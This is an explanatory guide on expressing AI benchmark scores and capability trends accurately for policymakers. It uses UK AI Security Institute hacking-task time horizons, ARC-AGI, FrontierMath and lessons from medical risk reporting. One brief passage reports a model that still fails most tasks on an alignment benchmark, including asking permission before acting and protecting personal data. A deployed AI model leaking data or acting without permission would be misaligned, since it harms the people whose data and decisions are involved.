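# Expressing AI capability progress in numbers for non-technical decision makers

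## What decision makers are told about AI progress, and what a good summary does

AI companies, government testing bodies and independent researchers regularly measure what AI models can do, and they publish most of their findings as numbers. An AI model is a program such as Claude, GPT or Gemini that writes text and code and can carry out tasks on a computer. Decision makers, meaning the people who have to act on the findings, are often ministers, legislators, senior officials or board members, and few of them have the training to check how a figure was measured. They receive a summary, usually a sentence or two long, for which somebody else has picked the number, chosen what to compare it with and left out most of the conditions attached to it.

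Some of these numbers also have legal consequences. The EU's AI Act uses test results in setting accuracy requirements for high-risk systems and in deciding which general-purpose models count as a systemic risk (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, 2025).

### How a test becomes a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI models. Eriksson et al. divide it into a test dataset, which pairs each input with the desired output, and a metric, which is the rule for judging how well the model did. Testers run the model on every item, apply the metric and report one number.

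GPQA, a typical case, is a test of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A model that gets 336 of them right scores 75%. People with PhDs get about 65%, according to *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford guide for policymakers. A score like this is bounded, because it cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%. The practical ceiling is sometimes lower, because the answer key can contain errors. *Benchmarks 101* (Aspen Digital, 2025) reports that researchers found wrong or unsupportable answers in the key for about 30% of the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam, another well-known test.

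The score also depends on how the testers ran the test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) limits a model to 2.5 million tokens (short chunks of text) on each of its hacking exercises. According to a footnote in AISI's May 2026 post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest exercises on every attempt under this limit, and solved the sixth on every attempt when the testers lifted it. In July, AISI said that readers should always take the computing budget into account when they interpret such results, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

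A change in a percentage is easy to misstate. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* announcement reported that the model scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract logic puzzles. The previous model scored 31.1%, according to the news site The Decoder. The difference between two percentages is measured in percentage points, so the score rose by 46 points. It also rose by 148%, to about two and a half times its old value. "Rose by 46%" would be wrong, since a 46% increase on 31.1% gives only 45.4%. Google's phrase, "more than double the reasoning performance", is a larger claim than any of these, because one set of puzzles cannot show on its own whether reasoning more than doubled.

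### Five forms of summary

Nearly every short statement about AI progress takes one of five forms.

- A percentage score is the share of a benchmark's tasks that a model solves, such as 77.1%.
- An error rate is the share that it fails, which in the same case is 22.9%.
- A rating or index is a number on a constructed scale, which analysts compute either from head-to-head contests between models (an Elo rating) or by combining results from many benchmarks (a composite index).
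- A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.
- A rate of growth is the speed at which one of these quantities changes, most often given as a doubling time, meaning how long the quantity takes to double.

The forms allow different arithmetic, so "twice as much" can be right for a time horizon and meaningless for an Elo rating.

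### How one figure lost its conditions

AISI's May 2026 post explains unusually carefully what its figure means. AISI estimated how long an expert would need for each hacking exercise, timing real people on more than a third of the exercises and relying on expert judgement for the rest. It then worked out the length of exercise that each model would complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes, which the post says holds for AISI's setup, with the token limit, on tasks similar to those in its collection. In February 2026 AISI had estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its estimate the previous November was a doubling every eight months.

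Ministers were already using a figure of this kind a month before the post appeared. On 15 April 2026, in *AI cyber threats*, an open letter to business leaders, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) wrote that according to AISI "frontier model capabilities are doubling every 4 months", compared with every eight months before. They may have had a newer estimate than 4.7 months, so the difference between the two figures doesn't prove a mistake. But they left out what AISI measures, which is the length of hacking exercises that a model completes four times in five under a fixed budget. "Capabilities" could mean any skill. The surrounding sentences in the letter are about cyber attacks, but others soon repeated the claim without them. The trade association techUK used nearly the same words in a briefing for members, *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*, and so did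 Computer Weekly. IoT Insider, a trade publication, reported that "AI capability is doubling roughly every four months". A board member who reads that version could reasonably take it to cover medical diagnosis, translation and legal research.

Other writers kept the conditions. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quoted AISI's full sentence, including the 80% and the token limit. The AI minister's summary was shorter and also good. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a written statement to Parliament of 7 September, Narayan (2026) reported that the length of cyber tasks that models could "reliably complete" had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the most recent models were well above the trend. This gives the quantity, the field and the starting date in one sentence.

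A report's opening pages can also leave out conditions that its body gives. The executive summary of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes performance in some areas as "doubling every eight months" but doesn't define performance. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write on an opening page of the *International AI Safety Report* that AI agents can "reliably" do some programming tasks that would take a person half an hour. They explain only later that "reliably" means 80% of the time, a rate they think is probably too low for many professions to let a system work alone. Newer models have long since passed the half-hour mark, but the word is still in use. Narayan used it too, and readers are unlikely to take it to mean that a system fails one time in five.

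### When a true number misleads

The April letter is a useful case because it started from a sound measurement. The UK's Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) deals with many similar cases. OSR's *A new definition* offers a working definition in which statistics mislead when someone uses them to make a descriptive statement that is accurate in itself but that the wider evidence would not support. In OSR's example, interest rates dip from March to April but stay above their January level. It is correct to say "rates fell from March to April", but "rates are falling" could mislead, and "rates are at an all-time low" is false.

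OSR used to define the term by what audiences would come away believing. It dropped that wording, partly because two people can accept the same fact and draw opposite conclusions about what ought to happen, and a regulator has no business choosing between them. It still asks how a reasonable person would understand a claim. For the writer of a briefing, though, the reader's beliefs are the whole point, because the reader is about to act on them, and OSR's difficulty goes away if the test asks only about facts. A summary misleads if readers come away with factual beliefs that the evidence does not support, even when every number in it is true. A summary calibrates if readers' estimates, forecasts and sense of uncertainty match the evidence afterwards. Anyone can check this by handing the summary to a reader, taking it away again and asking four things:

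1. What did the testers measure?
2. How large was the change?
3. What result do you expect next, and within what range?
4. What does the number leave open?

The third question can be answered for AISI's trend. When AISI refitted the trend with each model left out in turn, the doubling time ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months. At those rates, the length of task would grow by a factor of 5.3 to 7.6 in a year. It is sensible to allow a wider range, especially upwards, because the two newest models were already above the trend and AISI warns that its curve is not a prediction.

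Here is how the two ministerial versions do.

| Can the reader… | Kendall and Jarvis, April 2026 | Narayan, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| say what the testers measured? | No; "capabilities" could be anything | Mostly, though "reliably" is vague |
| estimate the size of the change? | No; the doubling has no unit | Partly; there is a pace but no length of task |
| forecast the next result? | Only as one figure, eightfold in a year | Roughly, with a hint that it may be too low |
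| name what the number leaves open? | No | No |

The September version is much better and still leaves a gap that is easy to miss. A doubling time without a starting level does not tell anyone whether models manage minutes or days. In May 2026 a briefing could have filled both gaps like this:

> In the AI Security Institute's hacking exercises, the length of task that the best models complete four times out of five has doubled about every five months since late 2024. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do this for tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The two newest models finish nearly all the longest tasks, which take eight hours or more, so the exercises can no longer measure them well. The institute limits the computing used on each task, and models do better when allowed more. The results do not show how models would perform against a defended network.

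That is about 90 words, and it would be hard to cut any of the five sentences without failing one of the questions.

### What the official and academic guides advise

Several institutions have written for decision makers about benchmarks, and most of their advice concerns the first and last of those questions.

The *International AI Safety Report* has the widest backing, with more than 100 experts involved and an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. It describes an "evaluation gap", in which models do very well on tests but less well in real settings. When the report came out in February 2026, leading models scored above 90% on undergraduate-level exams and above 80% on GPQA. But some tests are out of date or cover only a narrow set of tasks, and some models may have seen the questions during training, which lets them recite answers. The clearest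 warning comes from programming. In one study the report cites, an AI agent wrote code that worked, but people had to put significant effort into its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. A high score on a programming benchmark therefore does not show that a model can deliver finished software. The report also says that nobody keeps a single up-to-date account of what AI can do, which leaves policymakers with a "patchwork of benchmarks".

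Aspen Digital's primer suggests looking at a few of the test questions, which is probably the easiest useful check. Of two chemistry benchmarks, one might test predictions about molecules and the other lab safety. The primer's example of a misread result is radiology, where strong early scores may have put people off entering a profession that is now short of staff.

The Joint Research Centre's review is the most sceptical. Eriksson and colleagues gathered about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 and sorted the complaints into nine groups, including poor documentation of the test data, tests that do not measure what their names suggest, and developers gaming the results. *AI Benchmarks*, a shorter policy version, concludes that benchmarking "may be ill-suited to provide the assurances required by policymakers". The reviewers began with one well-known critical paper, followed its citations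 in both directions, and kept only work mainly about the faults of benchmarks. The review is therefore a good catalogue of what can go wrong, but it does not show how often these problems occur.

There is less evidence that policymakers misread scores than the warnings suggest. Turobov (2025), in *AI's perfect scores won't fix imperfect politics*, a commentary from Cambridge's Bennett Institute for Public Policy, argues that high scores lead policymakers to think AI is ready for sensitive political work. He asked one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whether the UK should adopt its compensation scheme for victims of infected blood. The model recommended sending the regulations back for revision, mostly on procedural grounds. That may well be poor political judgement, but the test was of a model's reasoning and involved no policymakers.

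The Stanford guide is the most practical of the group. In it, Salaudeen and colleagues ask what someone is claiming, what the testers tested, and whether the two match. They separate a criterion, which testers can measure directly (accuracy at arithmetic, say), from a construct, which they cannot (intelligence). They judge the match using five kinds of validity: whether the test covers the relevant cases, whether it agrees with an established standard, whether it captures the intended ability, whether the result carries over to other settings, and what consequences its use has.

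The paper's worked example considers three increasingly broad claims about a model that scores high on GPQA. The claim that the model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in three sciences is mostly supported. The claim that it can answer graduate-level questions across specialised scientific fields needs more evidence, such as results on questions from medicine or engineering and on some that are not multiple choice. The claim that it has general graduate-level reasoning is largely unsupported. The paper describes these ratings as subjective, and another panel might rate the claims a little differently, but the ordering is hard to dispute.

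The guide does not explain how to interpret the difference between two scores. A minister who follows it will know what the 77.1% is a percentage of, but not whether "more than double" fairly describes the rise from 31.1%.

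## Check what arithmetic the measure allows

Google's phrase "more than double the reasoning performance" is a ratio claim, because it gives one result as a multiple of another. Most summaries make weaker claims. "Model A is better than model B" only ranks two models, "the gain was large" describes the size of a difference, and "progress is speeding up" describes a rate. A number that supports a ranking may not support a ratio, so a writer should check which of these claims the measure allows before choosing the wording.

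### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

In the 1930s a British scientific committee debated for seven years whether anyone can measure a sensation, such as how loud a sound seems, and never agreed. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist Stevens (1946) replied that there are several kinds of measurement, and that the kind determines what people can properly do with the numbers.

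An ordinal scale gives an order and nothing more. Geologists rank minerals by hardness, for instance, and the step from 3 to 4 need not be the same size as the step from 4 to 5. On an interval scale equal steps do mean equal amounts, but the zero is a convention. A ratio scale has equal steps and a true zero, as length, weight and duration do. (Stevens also had a nominal scale, for numbers that only label things, like those on football shirts.)

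Temperature shows the difference between the last two. Going from 10°C to 20°C is the same rise as going from 20°C to 30°C, and this remains true in Fahrenheit, where the readings are 50, 68 and 86. But 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C. The ratio is two only because Celsius puts zero where water freezes, and in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 35.6 and 33.8. Ratios are meaningful on the Kelvin scale because it starts at absolute zero. In kelvins the two temperatures are 275.15 and 274.15, so the warmer is less than 0.4% hotter. Dates and durations differ in the same way, since two hours is twice as long as one hour but the year 2000 is not twice the year 1000.

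When a measure's scale is unclear, Stevens suggests changing all the values and checking whether they still serve their purpose. If adding the same amount to every value does no harm, the scale is not a ratio scale. If squaring every value does no harm, it is not an interval scale either. For example, a teacher who uses exam marks only to rank a class could square them all and get the same ranking, so for that purpose the marks are ordinal.

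Saying that "progress is speeding up" compares the gain in one period with the gain in another, so it requires a scale with equal steps. "Doubling every five months" also requires a true zero, because doubling is a ratio.

### From the score to the thing the reader cares about

As a count of tasks, a percentage score is on a ratio scale. Zero means no tasks solved, and a model that scores 20% has solved twice as many tasks as one that scores 10%. But a minister hardly ever cares about the tasks themselves. The puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 matter only as a sign of how well a model reasons, and twice the score doesn't necessarily mean twice the reasoning ability.

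Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI progress, separates the step from a score to the skill the test measured from the step from that skill to what the reader cares about. Suppose one pupil gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4. To compare them, a parent has to assume that the marks reflect how well the pupils answer questions of that kind, and that answering such questions reflects how good they are at maths. Even if both assumptions hold only loosely, the first pupil is probably better at maths. But it would be absurd to say that the first pupil is 50% better. Claims about ratios or the size of a difference hold only if both assumptions are close to exact.

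Ratios on a measure sometimes match ratios of the ability people care about. Someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional sprinter, because the time on the clock is more or less what people mean by "fast". According to Lewis, cases like football are more common. Running speed has a ratio scale, and faster players are better on average, but a player who runs 10% faster is not 10% better at football.

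Benchmarks have a further problem. Vaintrob (2026) points out in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* that a typical benchmark is a mixture of tasks that somebody chose, and that the choice stretches some parts of the scale and squeezes others. Ten extra points near the bottom may therefore stand for much more or much less improvement than ten extra points near the top. Vaintrob disclaims any real background in benchmarking or statistics, but a made-up example is enough to check the point.

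If a test has 10 easy tasks, 60 medium ones and 30 hard ones, and each year's new model is just good enough to solve the next group, the scores over three years will be 10%, 70% and 100%. On a test with 60 easy tasks, 30 medium ones and 10 hard ones, the same three models would score 60%, 90% and 100%. A briefing based on the first test would report a breakthrough in the second year, while one based on the other test would report that progress is slowing.

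Even a scale without this distortion would not show how much each point matters. Lewis contrasts an autopilot, where nearly all the value comes from removing the last fraction of a percent of errors, with scientific discovery, where succeeding a few times in a hundred could change a field.

A case from 2025 shows that even specialists can misjudge a model's wider ability from its score on one test. In December 2024 OpenAI reported that its o3 model had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark. According to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the benchmark's lead mathematician concluded that o3 would easily win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. The public could not yet try o3, but a smaller version, o3-mini, scored 32% on FrontierMath when it could run code and was nowhere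 near gold-medal level. Other models did reach that level in the summer of 2025. The mistake was to assume that a model which solves some research-level problems must find school-level ones easy, as a person usually would.

### What 60 new FrontierMath problems could mean

FrontierMath is also Vaintrob's main example. The research organisation Epoch AI built it from original problems by professional mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and a model gets one point for a right answer and none otherwise. Vaintrob works with the original set of 300 problems and imagines a model that scores 50% where its predecessor scored 30%, which means it solved 60 more problems. The new model may have become better at mathematics in general. Or it may have learned a single skill that was all the old model lacked to solve 60 fairly similar problems. The score is the same in both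 cases, but the difference would matter to a minister, because only a general improvement suggests that other mathematical work is about to become easier too.

Vaintrob gives no data on which is more likely, but Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) does. It pools 127 attempts at the benchmark by many models, using 290 problems that are not public. The one system that could search the web, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, solved 14 problems that no other system had solved. Epoch AI thinks web search explains this, since some of the problems require adapting obscure published results. If so, adding one tool raised the share of problems solved by at least one system by about five percentage points. Vaintrob's worry is therefore realistic, though 14 problems are far fewer than 60.

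The same data point to another explanation, better reliability, which may be the most important one. The best single attempt scored 29%, or about 85 problems, but 165 problems, or 57%, had been solved at least once by some model. A later model could therefore have gained 80 problems and reached 57% by reliably solving those same problems, without solving any that were new to AI. For many uses, reliability is what a buyer most wants, but it would be wrong to describe this gain as "models can now do new kinds of mathematics".

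Correcting errors in a test can also change its scores. In October 2025 Epoch AI assumed, as a cautious figure, that 10% of the FrontierMath problems contained errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a corrected version, released on 12 June 2026, fixed errors in 42% of them. It also removed 12 problems, leaving 338, of which 43 belong to the hardest group, Tier 4. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by a marketing and technology agency that collects published results, puts OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about 35% on Tier 4 before the correction and 72.5% after it. The size of the increase is only approximate, because the two scores come from different sources and the second has a margin of about seven points either way. Still, a reader comparing them would conclude that the model's ability in mathematics had doubled, when most of the change was probably in the test.

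According to the same article, which cites Epoch AI, the ranking of the models hardly changed, even though the mistake had ruined the distances between them. This is what we would expect from the argument about scales.

Epoch AI also suggests splitting the newly solved problems into those that some model had solved before and those that none had, to show what a rise consists of. On the October 2025 figures, a model that scored 70% would have solved 203 of the 290 problems, including at least 38 that no model had solved before. A writer who can get this split from the testers should use it. "The new model solved 60 more problems, of which earlier models had already solved 45 at least once" gives a minister far more information than "the score rose by 20 points".

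### When even the order is in doubt

The mix of tasks can also change how models rank. Vaintrob describes two Google models, one of which seemed to solve about 40% of the ordinary FrontierMath problems and 20% of the hardest, while the other solved about 60% and 5%. It is not obvious which is better at mathematics, and either could come out ahead depending on the mix of problems.

The ranking of the leading models also depends on which tasks are measured. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on an index that combines many benchmarks, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone. A summary that calls one model better than another therefore needs to name the tasks. Otherwise, the writer has chosen a mix of tasks for the reader.

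### How far the objections to this argument succeed

Schools, universities and employers judge people tolerably well by the percentage of questions they get right, so some people think that these limits are too strict. But Lewis notes that these institutions use the marks to set a pass mark or rank the candidates, which means they treat the marks as an order. This practice supports rankings and thresholds, but not "twice as good". It also suggests a good form of words, "better than nine out of ten qualified people on this test", provided that someone has given the test to qualified people. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, whom Vaintrob quotes, adds a caution about comparing AI systems with people. He observes that exams predict how people will perform at work because the two go together in people, and nobody can take it for granted that they go together in AI systems.

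A stronger reply is that some measures have natural units. Vaintrob accepts this and gives as examples the length of task a model can finish, the time people save by using AI, and the profit an AI agent makes. Hours and money have a true zero, so ten hours saved is twice five hours saved, whatever anyone thinks about intelligence. For these measures, the score corresponds almost exactly to the thing measured.

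The measure still has to be connected to what the reader cares about. It is fine to report that a pupil who finishes the homework in half the time is twice as fast, but that doesn't make the pupil twice as good at maths. Lewis makes the same point about AI task lengths: if they measured capability itself, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 would outweigh everything that happened in AI before it. He thinks economic measures are the least bad, mainly because decision makers care about them directly. No one has to explain to a finance minister why a doubling of unemployment would matter. The price customers pay for a better model shows what the improvement is worth to them, though not how much more capable the model is. This argument holds as long as the summary keeps the unit. "Staff finished these tasks in half the time" is sound, but "the AI is twice as capable" drops the unit that made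 the number meaningful.

Different natural units also give different impressions of progress. Lewis notes that AI companies' revenue has been growing exponentially, while any effect on employment is hard to see. A briefing that uses only one of these measures has to say which, and ideally why.

The third reply is that a score that has risen along a straight line for years may well go on doing so, whatever scale it uses. Vaintrob advises against extending trend lines for mixed benchmarks at all, which seems too strict. A forecast that a model will score 70% next year is a forecast about a test, and it needs no theory of capability. Epoch AI projected in 2025 that a model would reach 70% on the main part of FrontierMath in the first half of 2026. In June, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Fable 5 scored 87%,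 helped by a corrected answer key. But such a forecast doesn't establish what a score of 70% means. Lewis doesn't object to extending a trend to a threshold, but the trend is no evidence that reaching a certain score will mean the automation of a profession. A percentage also can't exceed 100%, so the line must eventually bend.

The statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson object more generally, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, that people still apply Stevens's categories without dealing with criticisms as old as the scheme. Stevens himself admitted that psychologists often average ordinal data, which is strictly improper, and that the results are often useful. Lewis agrees and gives the example of a survey in which people rate their agreement from 1 to 5. If one statement averages 3.3 and another 3.7, it is usually safe to conclude that people agree more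 with the second, though the gap of 0.4 means very little.

Some comparisons of distance are safe even on an ordinal scale, so the scales should not be treated as a list of forbidden calculations. On one version of one test, a rise from 10% to 60% is always a bigger gain than a rise from 30% to 50%, however the test maker mixed the tasks, because the larger rise contains the smaller one. People can also rank very unequal gaps without a proper unit. In Lewis's example, the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is plainly larger than the gap between Iceland and the United States. This kind of judgement fails when the gaps are similar in size or lie in different areas, which is the case for most comparisons between one year's AI models and the next.

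### The scale that each claim needs

The last column gives wording that a test result can support, because it refers only to the tasks tested or keeps the unit of measurement. The figures in the fourth row are invented.

| Claim | Scale it needs | Wording that a result can support |
|---|---|---|
| Order: "A is better than B" | Ordinal | "Claude Fable 5 solved more of the hardest FrontierMath problems than GPT-5.5" |
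| Distance: "the gain was large" | Interval | "Fable 5 solved 88% of them and GPT-5.5 about 75%" |
| Ratio: "twice as good" | Ratio | "Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about two and a half times as many ARC-AGI-2 puzzles as the model before it" |
| Change of rate: "progress is speeding up" | Interval | "On the same version of the test, the score rose by 10 points last year and 20 this year" |
| Steady growth: "doubling every five months" | Ratio | "The length of hacking task that models complete four times out of five doubled about every five months" |

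## Report a rise in a percentage score

Google's February 2026 announcement of Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the new ARC-AGI-2 score, 77.1%, but not the old one. It said the new score was "more than double" the old, so readers could work out that the old score was below 38.6%. The actual figure, 31.1%, appeared in press coverage such as The Decoder's *Google releases Gemini 3.1 Pro with improved reasoning capabilities*. A writer who has both scores can state the change in four ways.

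| Way of stating the change | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of scores | 77.1 ÷ 31.1 | 2.5 times the score |
| Difference | 77.1 − 31.1 | 46 percentage points more |
| Ratio of error rates | 22.9 ÷ 68.9 | one third of the errors |
| Ratio of odds | (77.1 ÷ 22.9) ÷ (31.1 ÷ 68.9) | 7.5 times the odds of success |

All four are correct, but they are likely to leave quite different impressions. Someone who hears "2.5 times" without the starting score will probably picture an ability that has more than doubled and could double again, which is impossible on this test. "46 points" gives the size of the change without its position. A rise from 5% to 51% is also 46 points, and so is a rise from 50% to 96%, and only the second produces a model that rarely fails. "One third of the errors" sounds like reliability, though the model still fails 23 puzzles in every 100. (The next section covers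 when an error rate is the better choice.)

Odds are the most likely of the four to mislead. The old model's odds of solving a puzzle were about 9 to 20 and the new model's are about 67 to 20, which gives the 7.5. Most people will take that to mean "7.5 times as likely", which would need a success rate of 233%. Statisticians like odds because they have no upper limit, but a briefing is better without them.

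### "Reasoning performance" and the puzzles

An ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after an unstated rule has changed them, and the solver has to apply the same rule to a new grid. Google first describes the test fairly, as one of a model's ability to solve "entirely new logic patterns". It then describes the same score more broadly, as "reasoning performance" in the next sentence and "improved intelligence" a paragraph later. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, likewise wrote of a step forward in "core reasoning (more than 2x 3 Pro)", in a post that the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*.

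Other results from the same release don't fit a general doubling. On MMMU Pro, a test that combines text with images, the new model scored 80.5% and the old one 81.0%, according to The Decoder. Among the users whose comments Mowshowitz collected, some found the model very smart, while one saw no real change from Gemini 3 Pro but said he might not have asked hard enough questions. A few people's impressions are weak evidence, but a doubling of something as broad as reasoning ought to have been easier to notice.

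People can also raise the score by building a system specifically for the puzzles. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry built on a freely available model, compressed to run on modest hardware. Several copies of the model write and test small programs to solve each puzzle, and another step inspects and revises the answers. The entry scored 87.22 on the contest's public leaderboard. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of the 2026 contest reached 91.25%, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. The contest uses its own set of puzzles, so these scores are not strictly comparable with Google's, but few people would conclude that the contest entries reason better than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

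The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* recounts a similar argument about an earlier system from the company Poetiq. An observer objected that the system's approach was specific to ARC-AGI and might not carry over to real work. Poetiq replied that the solver was specialised but the system behind it was general. Poetiq may be right, but a puzzle score can't show it. The puzzles do test a useful ability, since the solver has to find a rule it has not seen before. A summary can say that and leave out the word "reasoning".

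### Why ratio claims shrink as models improve

A score can't exceed 100%, so a later model can score at most 1 ÷ p times as high as a model that scored p. That limit is 3.2 for a score of 31.1% and 1.25 for a score of 80%. No later model can score more than 1.3 times as high as Gemini 3.1 Pro on ARC-AGI-2, however capable it is.

OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark in May 2025, according to *ARC-AGI-2*, the paper in which Chollet and colleagues introduced the test. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*).

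| Model | Score | Multiple of the score above | Points gained | Largest multiple still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, May 2025 | 3% | | | 33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 31.1% | 10.4 | 28 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 77.1% | 2.5 | 46 | 1.3 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 95.8% | 1.2 | 19 | 1.04 |

Neither the multiples nor the error rates for these four models are a safe guide to whether progress sped up or slowed down. The models come from two companies, were not always the best of their date, and are three to nine months apart. A minister who saw only the multiples of 10.4, 2.5 and 1.2 could reasonably conclude that progress had nearly stopped. The error rates are 97%, 69%, 23% and 4%. They fell by 29%, then by two thirds, then by more than four fifths, which looks like acceleration.

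Reporting points instead of multiples has limited benefit, because only 22.9 points were left to gain after February 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored 94.3% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, so no later score can be more than 1.06 times as high. When scores are this close to 100%, decision makers should know that the test can no longer show much improvement, so a small rise is not evidence of a slowdown.

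### Why a tiny starting score makes a huge ratio

A rise from 3% to 95.8% is a 32-fold increase. The first 28 points, from 3% to 31.1%, multiplied the score by ten, while the remaining 65 points only tripled it.

The multiple also depends heavily on the starting score. If o3 had scored 2%, the rise would have been 48-fold, and if it had scored 4%, 24-fold. A final score of 90% instead of 95.8% would still have given a 30-fold rise. "32 times" therefore mainly reflects how badly the earliest model did. If the starting score is zero, the multiple can't be calculated.

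Claims like this still appear regularly. In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 37.6% on the alignment part of a benchmark called GDPx, "4x the previous best" of 9.3%. Alignment here roughly means whether a model behaves as people would want. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks, where Astra asked permission before acting and did not leak personal data. The arithmetic is correct, but the model still failed more than six times in ten. Mowshowitz, who quotes the claim, calls Astra "pretty misaligned" in the same post. A board member who read only that Astra was four times better aligned would have learned very little about whether to trust it.

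A low starting score can also magnify changes that have nothing to do with the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, before and after OpenAI changed how it ran the test. The later section on uncertainty covers this problem.

### Multiple-choice tests have a higher floor

Guessing works quite often on a multiple-choice test, but almost never on an ARC puzzle, where the solver has to draw the answer. GPQA has four options per question, so the scale effectively starts at about 25%, the score a model would get if it knew nothing.

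If a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the options, the share of questions it knew is (p − g) ÷ (1 − g), where p is its score and g is the chance of a lucky guess. On a four-option test, a rise in score from 40% to 70% means the share known rose from 20% to 60%. The share known tripled, while the score rose to 1.75 times its earlier value. A rise in score from 25% to 50% on the same test means the model went from knowing none of the answers to knowing a third of them, although the score only doubled.

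Correcting for guessing also changes comparisons with people. If PhDs score about 65% on GPQA and a model scores 75%, the corrected scores are 53% and 67%, so the gap widens from 10 points to about 13.

The formula's assumption is crude. A model that can rule out two wrong options will guess right half the time, and the formula will count some of that partial knowledge as full knowledge. The corrected figure is therefore better for checking the writer's wording than for publishing. In the briefing, "guessing would score 25%" is enough.

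### When a harder test replaces an easy one

AI models quickly reach scores at or near the maximum on benchmarks. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 100% on a hacking test called ExploitBench. Test makers respond by releasing harder versions, which makes scores appear to fall.

ARC-AGI has changed versions twice. In one week of February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on the original puzzles and 77% on the second version. In March the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals an AI agent has to discover for itself (Buntz 2026, a news report in R&D World). According to the foundation's own paper, leading models scored under 1% at the launch. A chart of "the best ARC score" would have dropped from about 85% in February to almost zero in March, although no model had become worse. By September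 it would have risen to 62.7%, or to 99.9% on a different test setup.

A writer should therefore never join scores from two versions of a test in a single line. To compare the versions, the writer should report one model's scores on both, as with the 98% and 77% above, so that readers can see how much of the drop comes from the harder questions. If nobody has run the same model on both, the writer should start a new series and explain why.

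### What medical experiments show about ratios

Doctors have argued for decades about the same choice in reporting drug trials. If 10% of untreated people break a hip within three years, and 5% of those who take a drug do, the drug cuts the risk by 50% in relative terms and by 5 percentage points in absolute terms. The result can also be reported as the number needed to treat, which here means that 20 people must take the drug for one of them to avoid a fracture.

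The example comes from *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information* (Akl and colleagues, 2011), a review for Cochrane, an organisation that publishes reviews of medical evidence. It covers 35 studies with 83 comparisons, in which researchers gave health professionals or members of the public the same facts in different forms. Akl and colleagues express the results as standardised mean differences, meaning the gap between two groups' average answers divided by the usual spread of individual answers.

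| Relative reduction compared with absolute reduction | Standardised difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| How persuasive people found it | 0.66 | 0.51 to 0.81 |
| How large the benefit seemed | 0.41 | 0.03 to 0.79 |
| How well people understood it | 0.02 | −0.39 to 0.43 |

A difference of 0.66 is fairly large. If the answers follow a bell curve, about three in four people who saw "cuts the risk by 50%" were more persuaded than the average person who saw "5 points lower". They understood the facts no better, though the interval for understanding is wide enough to include a moderate effect in either direction. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a 2013 guide for people who write patient information, concludes that relative figures reduce understanding. People understood the number needed to treat less well than either of the other forms, which is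 a reason not to invent an AI version of it, such as "one extra puzzle solved for every 2.2 attempted".

*How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 100 studies and again found that relative differences influence people more than absolute ones. An earlier meta-analysis of 31 experiments found the same, but the size of the effect varied a lot, and the wording of the two forms explained much of the variation. Doctors seemed harder to sway than patients, but most of that difference disappeared once the analysis allowed for study design.

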